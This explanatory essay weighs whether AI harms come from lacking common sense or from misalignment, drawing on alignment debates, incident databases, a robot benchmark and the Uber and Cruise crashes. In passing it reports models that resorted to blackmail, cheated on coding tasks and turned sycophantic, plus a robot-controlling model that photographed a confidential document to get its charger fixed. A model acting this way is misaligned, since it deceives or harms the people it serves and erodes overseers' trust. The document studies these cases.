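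That roughly describes what common sense does for a human cleaner. On this view, alignment researchers have taken up the problem that Cyc failed to solve, which is how to give a machine the vast body of knowledge that people share but leave unstated. Alignment research and common-sense research do overlap in places. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), for example, cites the 1969 paper by McCarthy and Hayes.

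Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates how much a request leaves out. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device that can bring about any outcome he specifies. He asks for her to be far from the centre of the building, and the device can grant this wish by throwing her out of it. He would also have to specify that she be alive, unburned, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. The device has a button for regretted wishes and avoids outcomes that lead him to press it, but it can do this by dropping a burning beam on him before he reaches the button. The example is good evidence that wishes are incomplete, but the device has no mind, so the example cannot show what a machine that understood the wish would do.

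The frame problem also differs from the vase problem. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to work out what *will* stay the same, while the owner of the vase wants a robot to respect what *should* stay the same. A robot with a perfect solution to the frame problem would predict that the vase will break, but it would still need a reason to go around it. A robot that had the reason but could not make the prediction would also break the vase. Teaching a robot common sense can enable it to make the prediction and tell it that people like their vases whole, but does not by itself make the robot take that preference into account in its decisions.

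Some methods try to prevent side effects without this information. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a simple game that contains a box and an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal. A performance score, separate from the reward, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, because it cannot be moved back. Most of the methods the paper reviews compare the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. An agent that keeps those effects small can avoid getting the box stuck without knowing what boxes are for.

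Avoiding irreversible changes can replace some common sense, but a robot that avoided all of them would be useless in a kitchen, where it couldn't even crack an egg. It still needs everyday knowledge to tell acceptable changes, like cracking an egg, from harmful ones, like destroying a passport.

Russell proposes to make the machine uncertain about its objective. Its job is to satisfy people's preferences, but it has to infer them from what people do, say and leave alone. It therefore tends to avoid disturbing things whose value it does not know. In the simplest version, the machine rates an action by averaging over the things a person might want:

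expected value of an action = Σ_w P(w) × V(action, w)

Here w is one possible set of wishes, P(w) is the probability the machine assigns to it, and V is how good the action would be if those were the person's wishes. Suppose the robot clearing the table finds a small booklet, which is a passport. Throwing it away is worth 1 point if the owner has no use for it and −1,000 points if the owner needs it, while leaving it on the table is worth zero. If the robot assigns a 5 percent chance to the owner needing the booklet, throwing it away is worth 0.95 − 50 = −49.05, so the robot leaves it. If the robot assigns a 0.01 percent chance, throwing it away is worth 0.9999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, so the robot throws it away.

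The second robot aims only to do what its owner wants, and its arithmetic is correct, but it fails because it does not know that such booklets matter. Russell describes a similar danger in machines that learn from behaviour. If a machine assumed that people always act rationally, it might watch a chess player blunder and conclude that the player preferred to lose. Russell's machine is designed to act on what it knows of people's wishes, unlike Bensinger's genie, but this makes it depend heavily on common sense to get those wishes right. Much alignment work therefore includes teaching common sense, but a machine can still have that knowledge without any concern for what people want, or the reverse.

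### What language models change

In Bensinger's essay, programmers write the genie's goal by hand. Developers instead train a language model, first on human text and then partly on people's judgements of its answers. The model can usually explain what a request means and what would be a bad way to fulfil it.

Barnett argued from this in 2023 that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment easier than they once did. He distinguishes two tasks: obtaining a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about that function. He thinks MIRI had expected both to be hard, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone a long way towards the first. A genie might understand human values but keep silent or lie about them, whereas people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is bad and generally get a sensible answer. Barnett adds that GPT-4 also generally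 does what its users intend rather than what they literally say.

Barnett's example is a talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, but Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at such a task. Barnett does not say that GPT-4 cares about human values. By his rough account, MIRI's researchers reply that getting an AI to care was always the difficult part.

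Critics made the same reply in 2025. One argued, in an exchange titled *Alignment is not that hard*, that a model's answers can show perfect comprehension of human values while its training steers it towards something else. The argument is logically sound, since a model can answer a question about kindness correctly without acting kindly. But Barnett was also talking about how models act, and when a model does what millions of users meant, that is direct evidence that its understanding usually guides its actions.

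MIRI's comparison with contraception also fits language models less well than the genie. *Thoughts about how RLHF and related prosaic approaches could work* points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no such concept to attach a motive to. Language models already have some concept of kindness, and developers should in principle be able to find and strengthen it. In practice, they strengthen whatever raises the score they have chosen. If the score comes from people's approval, a model may learn to please its raters, which is only sometimes the same as being kind.

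Yudkowsky and Soares make the pessimistic case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that the preferences of a mature AI will be practically impossible to predict from its training. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said AI systems are grown rather than crafted, so they come to do things nobody asked for. Their evidence includes a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely flattering after an update. They give little weight to friendly behaviour because developers trained the models until they behaved that way.

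Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the same suspicion could apply to anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. They describe the misbehaviour on the list as rare, and as human rather than alien. They also reject the comparison with evolution, because evolution could shape behaviour only through the genome, while training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think training is more like upbringing, in that someone raised in a culture that regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably come to agree.

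Their reply is convincing about how present models usually behave, but the exceptions still need explaining, even if humans behave in similar ways. A student who cheats in an exam knows what the examiner wants. Likewise, a model that cheats on a coding task can probably say that its user wanted a working program, but understanding this has not led it to supply one. Such cases are better evidence for Bensinger's distinction than the genie was, although they do not show that the model has a settled goal of its own.

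The genie debate mostly overlooks a third possibility, that an AI has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it. Bensinger's genie knows everything relevant and does not care, while Hibbard's foolish machine does not know. The chat assistants that recommended walking to the car wash fit neither description, since they knew what a car wash is for and had nothing to gain from a bad answer. Other experiments have also found models that fail in this way. Such failures look like misalignment if we consider what the system knew, but like honest mistakes if we consider what it was trying to do.

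*Alignment is proven tractable* argues that language models show developers can give a machine a workable but brittle version of human values. Users can defeat it with deliberate tricks, and it sometimes fails without them. The essay also calls these models the easiest possible version of the alignment problem, because they have no effective long-term memory and need to stay aligned only until their context resets. That advantage shrinks when an agent keeps records and works on one task for a long time.

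*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI can follow instructions safely without a perfect copy of human values, as long as it is strongly disposed to reject options that involve going rogue. This lowers the standard for motivation but still relies heavily on common sense, because an AI can refuse a harmful action only if it recognizes the harm. An AI that would never knowingly destroy its user's photographs may still delete the folder that holds them because it looks like junk.

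## What incident databases say about causes

We can argue that an AI could do harm through ignorance alone, but we can learn how often this happens only from records of real events. The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that began in November 2020. Anyone can submit a case, usually with news stories as evidence. Editors review submissions and group reports of the same event into one incident. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

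### The MIT categories

Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues risks from AI, use a language model to classify these incidents from the reports. The model assigns each incident to one of seven domains, such as discrimination, misinformation and malicious use, and to one of about two dozen subdomains. It also records whether the main cause was an AI or a human, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release.

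In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gave totals for 988 incidents. The domain for failures of AI systems held 261 of them, and 253 of those (25.6 percent of all incidents) were in one subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness". That leaves 8 for the domain's other four subdomains, which are AI pursuing its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and the welfare of AI systems. At most 0.8 percent of all incidents were therefore classified as an AI pursuing its own goals.

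These figures are weak evidence that AI does far more harm through incompetence than through misalignment. The subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals covers any system that acts in conflict with human goals or values, especially those of its designers or users. The biased loan program would fit that description, but the language model would probably classify it under unfair discrimination. Each incident gets only one subdomain, so the program would then not be counted among the 8. Other misaligned systems could be missing for the same reason.

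"Lack of capability or robustness" is just as loose, since it covers any system that does not work reliably under varying conditions. It would include a camera blinded by the sun, a software bug and a gap in medical knowledge, none of which is a failure of common sense. Other categories contain some commonsense failures. For example, the advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza would fit "false or misleading information", which had 105 incidents. The number of commonsense failures in the database could therefore be above or below 253.

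The count is also incomplete and unstable. It covers about 72 percent of the incidents in the database in March 2026, and the page still showed the same totals in August. In 2025, the AI Incident Database listed 270 incidents in the whole domain, 252 of them under lack of capability, which left 18 for the other subdomains. New cases could not have reduced that number to the current 8, so at least ten incidents must have been relabeled or dropped from the count. A newer overview from the MIT AI Risk Repository, online in November 2026, ranks malicious actors first among the domains and system failures second. It describes about half of all incidents as intentional, up from 42 percent in the count of 988, but its summary gives no new figure for lack of capability.

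### CSET's random sample

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a smaller count in October 2025. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database by how the harm came about. Intentional harm came from systems designed to do damage, misuse of ordinary systems, or attacks on them. Unintentional harm came from AI failures, failures of human oversight, or what Hoffmann calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage because of the setting it is used in. An incident could have more than one cause. AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other cause.

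That is 44.5 percent, well above MIT's 25.6 percent, but Hoffmann's category is wider. It covers any error, malfunction, loss of performance or biased output, and one of its examples is generative AI that spreads misinformation. Adding MIT's 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and 105 of false information to its 253 gives 473, or 48 percent. Chance alone could move a figure from a sample of 200 by about seven points either way, so the two counts may differ mainly in how they define the category.

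Hoffmann's examples show how little we can learn about common sense from either figure. Arkansas used an algorithm to set home care hours for people with disabilities, based on a health questionnaire. Many people lost hours although their health had not changed. A lawsuit forced an inspection, which showed that the program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, causing wrong results for more than 19 percent of beneficiaries.

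The program could not turn the answers into a suitable number of hours, which is a capability gap. But working out the right number takes expertise, so the error looks more like a software fault or missing specialist knowledge than a commonsense failure. An ordinary adult would probably have questioned a drastic cut for somebody whose condition had not changed, but only if they could see last year's figures. The harm was a mistake, because the program did not know, in the everyday sense, what its numbers meant for anyone. If the formula was a poor measure of the care people needed, the goal could also be called misspecified.

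The database also contained at least eleven incidents in which police arrested the wrong person because of faulty face recognition. These were failures of perception, and an adult comparing the same two photographs might have made the same error. If the software made such errors more often for one racial group, it would resemble the loan program, which counts as misaligned under Shah and colleagues' "intrinsic reasons" definition. Common sense was more relevant to the police, who could have checked where the suspect had been before making an arrest.

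The clearest failure of common sense among these examples was human. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who took an English test on behalf of immigrants to Britain. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations. Almost any adult told that 97 percent of candidates had cheated would suspect the software. The software was meant to compare voices, not to judge whether the overall result was plausible. Hoffmann therefore classifies the case under human oversight rather than AI failure, and suggests that the reviewers trusted the machine too much.

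A count of AI failures can also miss commonsense failures by machines. Starbucks used a program that set employees' shifts according to expected customer numbers, so their schedules changed constantly, often at short notice. A human manager would know without being told that people need to plan their lives and rely on a steady income. Hoffmann classifies the case as integration harm because the program did what its designers built it to do.

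### The missing category

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* page shows three taxonomies in use: MIT's, CSET's, and one called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). The fields on its *CSETv1 Charts* page include the sector, the system's autonomy and unequal treatment, but not the cause of the failure. GMF is the most likely of the three to record failures of common sense, because its purpose is to identify technical causes.

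*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes how annotators assign causes to incidents. An annotator first establishes what the system was for, then looks up similar incidents and infers which technology the system probably used. From this, the annotator infers what went wrong and marks each cause as "known" or "potential". In the paper's example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The paper lists distributional bias and limited training data as the causes. These labels help explain the mistranslation but don't record whether anyone should have realized that the man meant no harm.

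On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known causes are generalization failure (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and the risk of generating misinformation (36). The most common potential causes include limited datasets and underfitting (a model too simple for its data). None of these labels is specifically for failures of common sense, but annotators can add their own labels, so a rarely used one may exist.

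Even the closest label, "generalization failure", doesn't separate a capability gap from an alignment gap. It could describe a household robot that throws away a passport because it never saw one in training, but it could equally describe the CoinRun agent, which Langosco and colleagues regard as having the wrong goal.

None of the incident databases found so far codes for common sense. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares the main fields of four incident collections, including one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those fields cover things such as harm, severity, location and sector. The paper's own registry of 487 records about AI agents adds fields for an agent's autonomy, its tools and what set off the event. It separates out 92 safety failures that happened without an attacker, but it has no field for whether an adult would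 have known better.

Someone could count commonsense failures by reading each case and asking what an ordinary adult would have done with the same information. Reviews of a similar size exist. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) examined 283 cases in which the technology itself had failed and grouped them by the kind of failure. But counting commonsense failures also requires knowing what information the system had, and many reports do not make that clear.

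### How much depends on the definition

de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, attribute 83.6 percent of the workplace incidents they studied to "misaligned AI". They used the same database in which MIT's count leaves at most 8 incidents for AI pursuing its own goals. The difference is that they call a system misaligned if it performs a task with traits other than those workers would have preferred.

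The researchers started with 1,256 incidents and used a language model to find the 214 that happened at work and involved tasks from their survey. In the survey, 202 workers had rated what they wanted from AI for particular tasks, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as imaginative and practical. The researchers then used the language model to judge from news reports whether the AI in each incident had shown a trait opposite to the one workers wanted, and whether the incident would still have happened if it had shown the preferred trait. By these judgments, 179 of the 214 incidents involved an unwanted trait and would not have happened with the preferred one.

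The most common mismatch, found in 58.8 percent of the tasks with a mismatch, was that workers wanted a precise system and got a basic one. Many people would call such a system incapable rather than misaligned. The test is also likely to give a positive result, because a precise system would have avoided most errors. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes as firmly as a controlled experiment can.

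They also asked 197 developers which traits they would want. In about a quarter of the mismatched tasks, the developers wanted the same traits as the workers but the system lacked them, which suggests a capability gap. In the others, the developers had different priorities, such as speed where workers wanted explanations. Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers, for example, automated decisions to fire them based largely on punctuality, and penalized them for delays caused by traffic and bad weather. This was a commonsense failure, because any adult would know that a traffic jam makes drivers late, but the goal was also misspecified, because punctuality was a poor measure of good work.

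An older CSET scheme gives a figure in between. Pairs of annotators classified about 100 incidents and could give each more than one label. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, they labelled 45 as failures of "specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator, and 35 as failures of robustness, meaning that the system became unsafe because of its surroundings or inputs. They found the cause unclear in 22. The share of incidents attributed to something like misalignment is thus under 1 percent, about 45 percent or 84 percent, depending on who classified the incidents. The three samples differ, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

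Sources also use the word "failure" differently. Hoffmann treats attacks on AI systems as a separate cause of harm, but *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) counts weaknesses that attackers exploit as AI failures.

### Limits of the records

The database relies on press reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, find that such sources give too much weight to sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too little to slow or widespread harm. This bias could overstate or understate the harm from failures of common sense. An absurd mistake may get coverage even if it does little damage, while a program that gives a disabled person too few hours of care may go unnoticed for years. Results can also depend on a few sources.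 In the main group that Kumar and colleagues analysed, 24 percent of records involved actual harm, but this rose to 40 percent when they excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records.

The databases also lack a denominator, meaning a figure for how much people use the systems in question. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, a raw count mixes three quantities, which can be written as a product:

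recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Recorded incidents could double because AI became twice as dangerous, because people used it twice as much, or because journalists reported twice as many of its failures. Entries also vary greatly in how many harms they cover, so a percentage of incidents can't be read as a percentage of harm. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Some summarized many cases, and together the 12 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

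It is even harder to learn why a system acted as it did. Pittaras and McGregor write that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an incident, and their annotators marked only about half of their labels as "known". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent, and mentions the use of language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. When the report is a news story, these inferences can draw only on what the journalist found out about the system's reasoning. Such a story can report that a robot threw away a passport, but it usually cannot establish whether this happened because the robot lacked knowledge of what a passport is.

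People also disagree about how to classify the same reports. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified 10 incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on risk level under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final choice of domain about as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But with only 10 incidents, one changed label moves the rate of agreement on domains by 0.10.

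The sample of 10 incidents contained one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three largest. Only two came from the system failures domain, far too few to test whether a model can distinguish a lack of capability from an AI pursuing its own goals. The best model matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every set of categories, but this was after the researchers had used the same 10 incidents to improve one of the prompts. They plan a larger study with separate test cases, and then a reclassification of the whole database.

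The share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The number of these failures may still have risen, because their share also falls when other categories grow faster. For example, if capability failures rose from 40 of 100 incidents in one year to 60 of 300 in a later year, their number would grow by half while their share fell from 40 to 20 percent.

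The other categories grew quickly. The shares for fraud and for false or misleading information have risen since 2022, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the MIT count, incidents of fraud and manipulation rose from 105 to 193, while those classified under lack of capability rose from 252 to 253. Some capability failures may have moved to another category as chatbots spread, because a chatbot that invents a fact is likely to count as misinformation. Alternatively, systems may have become more reliable. If capability failures grew by half while use grew tenfold, failures per use would have fallen by 85 percent.

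## Physical common sense in driverless cars and robots

News stories can rarely establish why an AI system did harm, but the evidence is better for robots and driverless cars. Researchers can give a robot a household task and read the reasoning its software records at each step. A driverless car logs what its sensors detected and what its software predicted, often with timing precise to a fraction of a second.

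### Tests of language models in robots

Early tests of physical common sense were written quizzes. Each question in PIQA, from 2019, described a household goal and two proposed ways of reaching it, and the model had to pick the one that would work. A robot in a kitchen has to generate the options itself and detect when something has gone wrong.

In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), the AI testing company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a real robot for six tasks based on a request to pass the butter. The robot was a small wheeled base with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It had no arms, so the tasks measured planning and judgement rather than dexterity. At each step the model received images and a map, reasoned in writing and chose one action, such as driving a set distance or sending a message. Three people did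 the same tasks by remote control with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Average of six models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages delivered to the door | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package probably holds the butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 10% | 67% |
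| Reach a distant room in several short drives | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole errand | 27% | 100% |

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts overall, while the humans succeeded in 95 percent. Each model tried each task only five times, so one lucky run raises its score on a task by 20 points. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60 percent on the task with several short drives, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, regardless of walls, and their failed attempts sometimes nudged the robot around the corner.

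Only some of these failures look like a lack of common sense. In one run, Claude correctly suspected that the butter was in a paper grocery bag, turned the robot for a better view, lost its bearings and gave up. The run counted as a failure, but wanting a closer look was sensible. Grok 4 showed less common sense when it announced that the butter had arrived and set off for the charging dock six seconds later, before anybody had confirmed taking it. Almost any adult would realize that the robot might drive away with the butter still on its tray.

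The robot also had trouble with stairs, for two reasons. At first a model drove it down them because the model lacked the information that the robot had wheels, and this stopped once the researchers supplied it. Another time, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people, but controlled it imprecisely and drove it off the edge. Someone who saw only the falls might wrongly conclude that the robot took no notice of stairs.

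One result was harder to interpret. The researchers made Claude believe that its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger if it sent a picture of a confidential document on somebody's laptop. Claude sent the picture. It may have given up a secret under pressure, but Sharrock and colleagues point out that it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

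The models in *Butter-Bench* date from 2025, and their successors are much more capable, so the scores are probably out of date. Robots are improving quickly too. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks at least six. Robots beat his test of everyday tasks within months. But doing a set task well is different from noticing that the task has changed, and every model in *Butter-Bench* failed to notice. Extra training for robotics didn't help with this either. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had such training, scored 27 percent overall and never noticed the missing user.

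Language models can nevertheless supply a lot of knowledge about robots. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, people had to program a robot dog to fetch a ball, and the team that used Claude accomplished more and worked faster on average. People could judge whether the program made sense before the dog moved, but when a model controls a robot directly, that judgement is left to the model.

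### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

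| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and travelling along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
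| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her at 39 mph, but the software failed to predict where she would go. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of the object's earlier positions. It then treated an unknown object as stationary, and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. For about four seconds, its prediction therefore switched between a stationary object and one moving along the road, although the positions it had measured, taken together, showed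 an object crossing the road.

Without identifying the object, an adult would have known that something moving towards their lane would probably keep coming, and that reclassifying it doesn't change how it has been moving. This knowledge is almost as basic as object permanence, which infants have. The software's part in the crash is therefore about as clear a failure of physical common sense as one could find.

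A rough calculation shows what that failure cost. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. The distance needed to stop from speed v with braking a is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which raises the stopping distance to about 42 metres. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 50 metres away. If the software had predicted at that moment that she would keep crossing, the car could have stopped in time within Uber's braking limits.

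Uber chose several of the rules the software followed. The design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and the software assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it had consistently recognized them as pedestrians, but it never consistently recognized Herzberg as one. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, if full braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to make the collision less severe. It relied on the operator to do that, but nothing warned her when the delay began.

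The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking system whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the other three, it cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph.

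Common sense in the software would probably have saved Herzberg, but an attentive operator or a cruder braking system that Uber had turned off might also have saved her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The fix added a missing ability, as one would expect if the failure was a capability gap.

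### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent.

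The first collision was hard to avoid. The taxi had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision between them. But its planning software considered only whether either of them would enter the taxi's path, not whether one might knock the other into it. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and she landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The taxi began to brake in the last quarter of a second and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

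Exponent compared this with what a human driver could have done. Drivers take about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and the taxi would have needed at least another 1.1 seconds to stop. Some drivers would have braked when they saw the Nissan hit a woman in the next lane, but Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. By that standard, the first collision was not a commonsense failure.

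The dragging is different because it happened after the software misclassified the collision. At the moment of impact, the lidar sensors that the taxi used to locate the collision detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision of the kind it had registered. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not treat the place as acceptable for stopping. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the taxi set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

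The taxi's sensors still recorded evidence that something was wrong. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. About 3.8 seconds after impact, the traction control came on because her body was resisting the taxi's movement. Two seconds later the software registered that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, treated this as a malfunction and stopped the taxi, without ever inferring that a person was under it.

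An adult could have put together three clues: a person was in front of the car a second earlier, the car had hit something, and the person was now nowhere in sight. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". That description is very close to the definition of a commonsense failure. According to notes from a Cruise interview, a contractor who monitored the taxi remotely said you could see and hear the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not verify this because it was unable to interview the contractor.

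The errors began with perception, since the sensors had mostly lost track of the woman. But an adult who had lost sight of someone in front of the car would stop and look, because the person could still be there. Exponent found that after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles the same way as a pedestrian, so consistently classifying her as a person would not have changed what it did next. It needed her location, or at least a way to detect that her location was unknown.

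Nothing in the analysis suggests that the taxi moved to finish a journey or avoid blame. Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible way to get out of traffic, and Cruise had chosen the rule for safety. By the intention criterion, as far as it applies to such software, the move was a mistake, although one could also call the rule a misspecified goal, because moving to the edge of the road was a poor stand-in for making the scene safe. The crash is good evidence for causal independence, meaning that a commonsense failure can do harm without any alignment gap.

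Investigators could find the step at which the relevant fact disappeared because the software in both cars had separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a route, and each part left a record. A robot controlled by one large neural network might not have separate steps to inspect. In the Cruise case, the public can check only some of the reasoning, because long passages about how the software worked are blacked out in the released copy of Exponent's analysis.

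### Recalls and crash rates

Waymo now runs thousands of driverless taxis in the United States, and its recalls include many cases where cars missed something a human driver would find obvious. Before a recall in June 2026, cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The recall covered almost 4,000 vehicles and followed incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

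The problem came back in eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. In another incident, police cars were holding back traffic by driving slowly across a freeway, and a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder trying to overtake them. California then banned the company from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It recalled the same cars a second time because they did not always stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to.

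The moving roadblock is probably the best example of missing common sense. The car evidently detected vehicles ahead, since it tried to get past them, but it did not infer that police who block every lane want everyone to stay behind. That inference requires as much social common sense as physical. The example of the cones is less clear. ABC13 Houston describes the fault in June as an inability to recognize construction zones and ramp closures, which could mean that the software missed the signs or detected them but inferred nothing from them.

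In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that could slow down or stop for a school bus, then pass it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Human drivers wait because a child may walk out from behind the bus. Slowing down suggests that the car had detected the bus, but it may have lost track of the lights or misjudged when the stop was over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for car safety, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under examination happened after Waymo said it had fixed the software. The inquiry is meant to find the causes and assess the repair.

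Davis and Marcus's long tail would lead us to expect a repair to work for the known cases and fail for the next ones. A driver who understands why a road is closed doesn't need to learn about cones, ramp signs and police cars separately. If the software learns each of these as its own pattern, there will always be another pattern it hasn't learned. But repeated failures could also come from an unreliable detector, and we can't tell from the recalls alone which was the cause.

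Waymo has barred its cars from freeways until it is confident that they can handle closed lanes. This keeps them out of freeway construction zones, regardless of what they fail to understand. Rivers compares the ban to Waymo's response to a recall over flooded roads earlier in 2026.

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. By this measure, the cars are much safer than human drivers even though they lack some common sense. Even if that lack caused every one of their serious crashes, it would do far less damage over the same distance than the tiredness, drink and distraction of human drivers.

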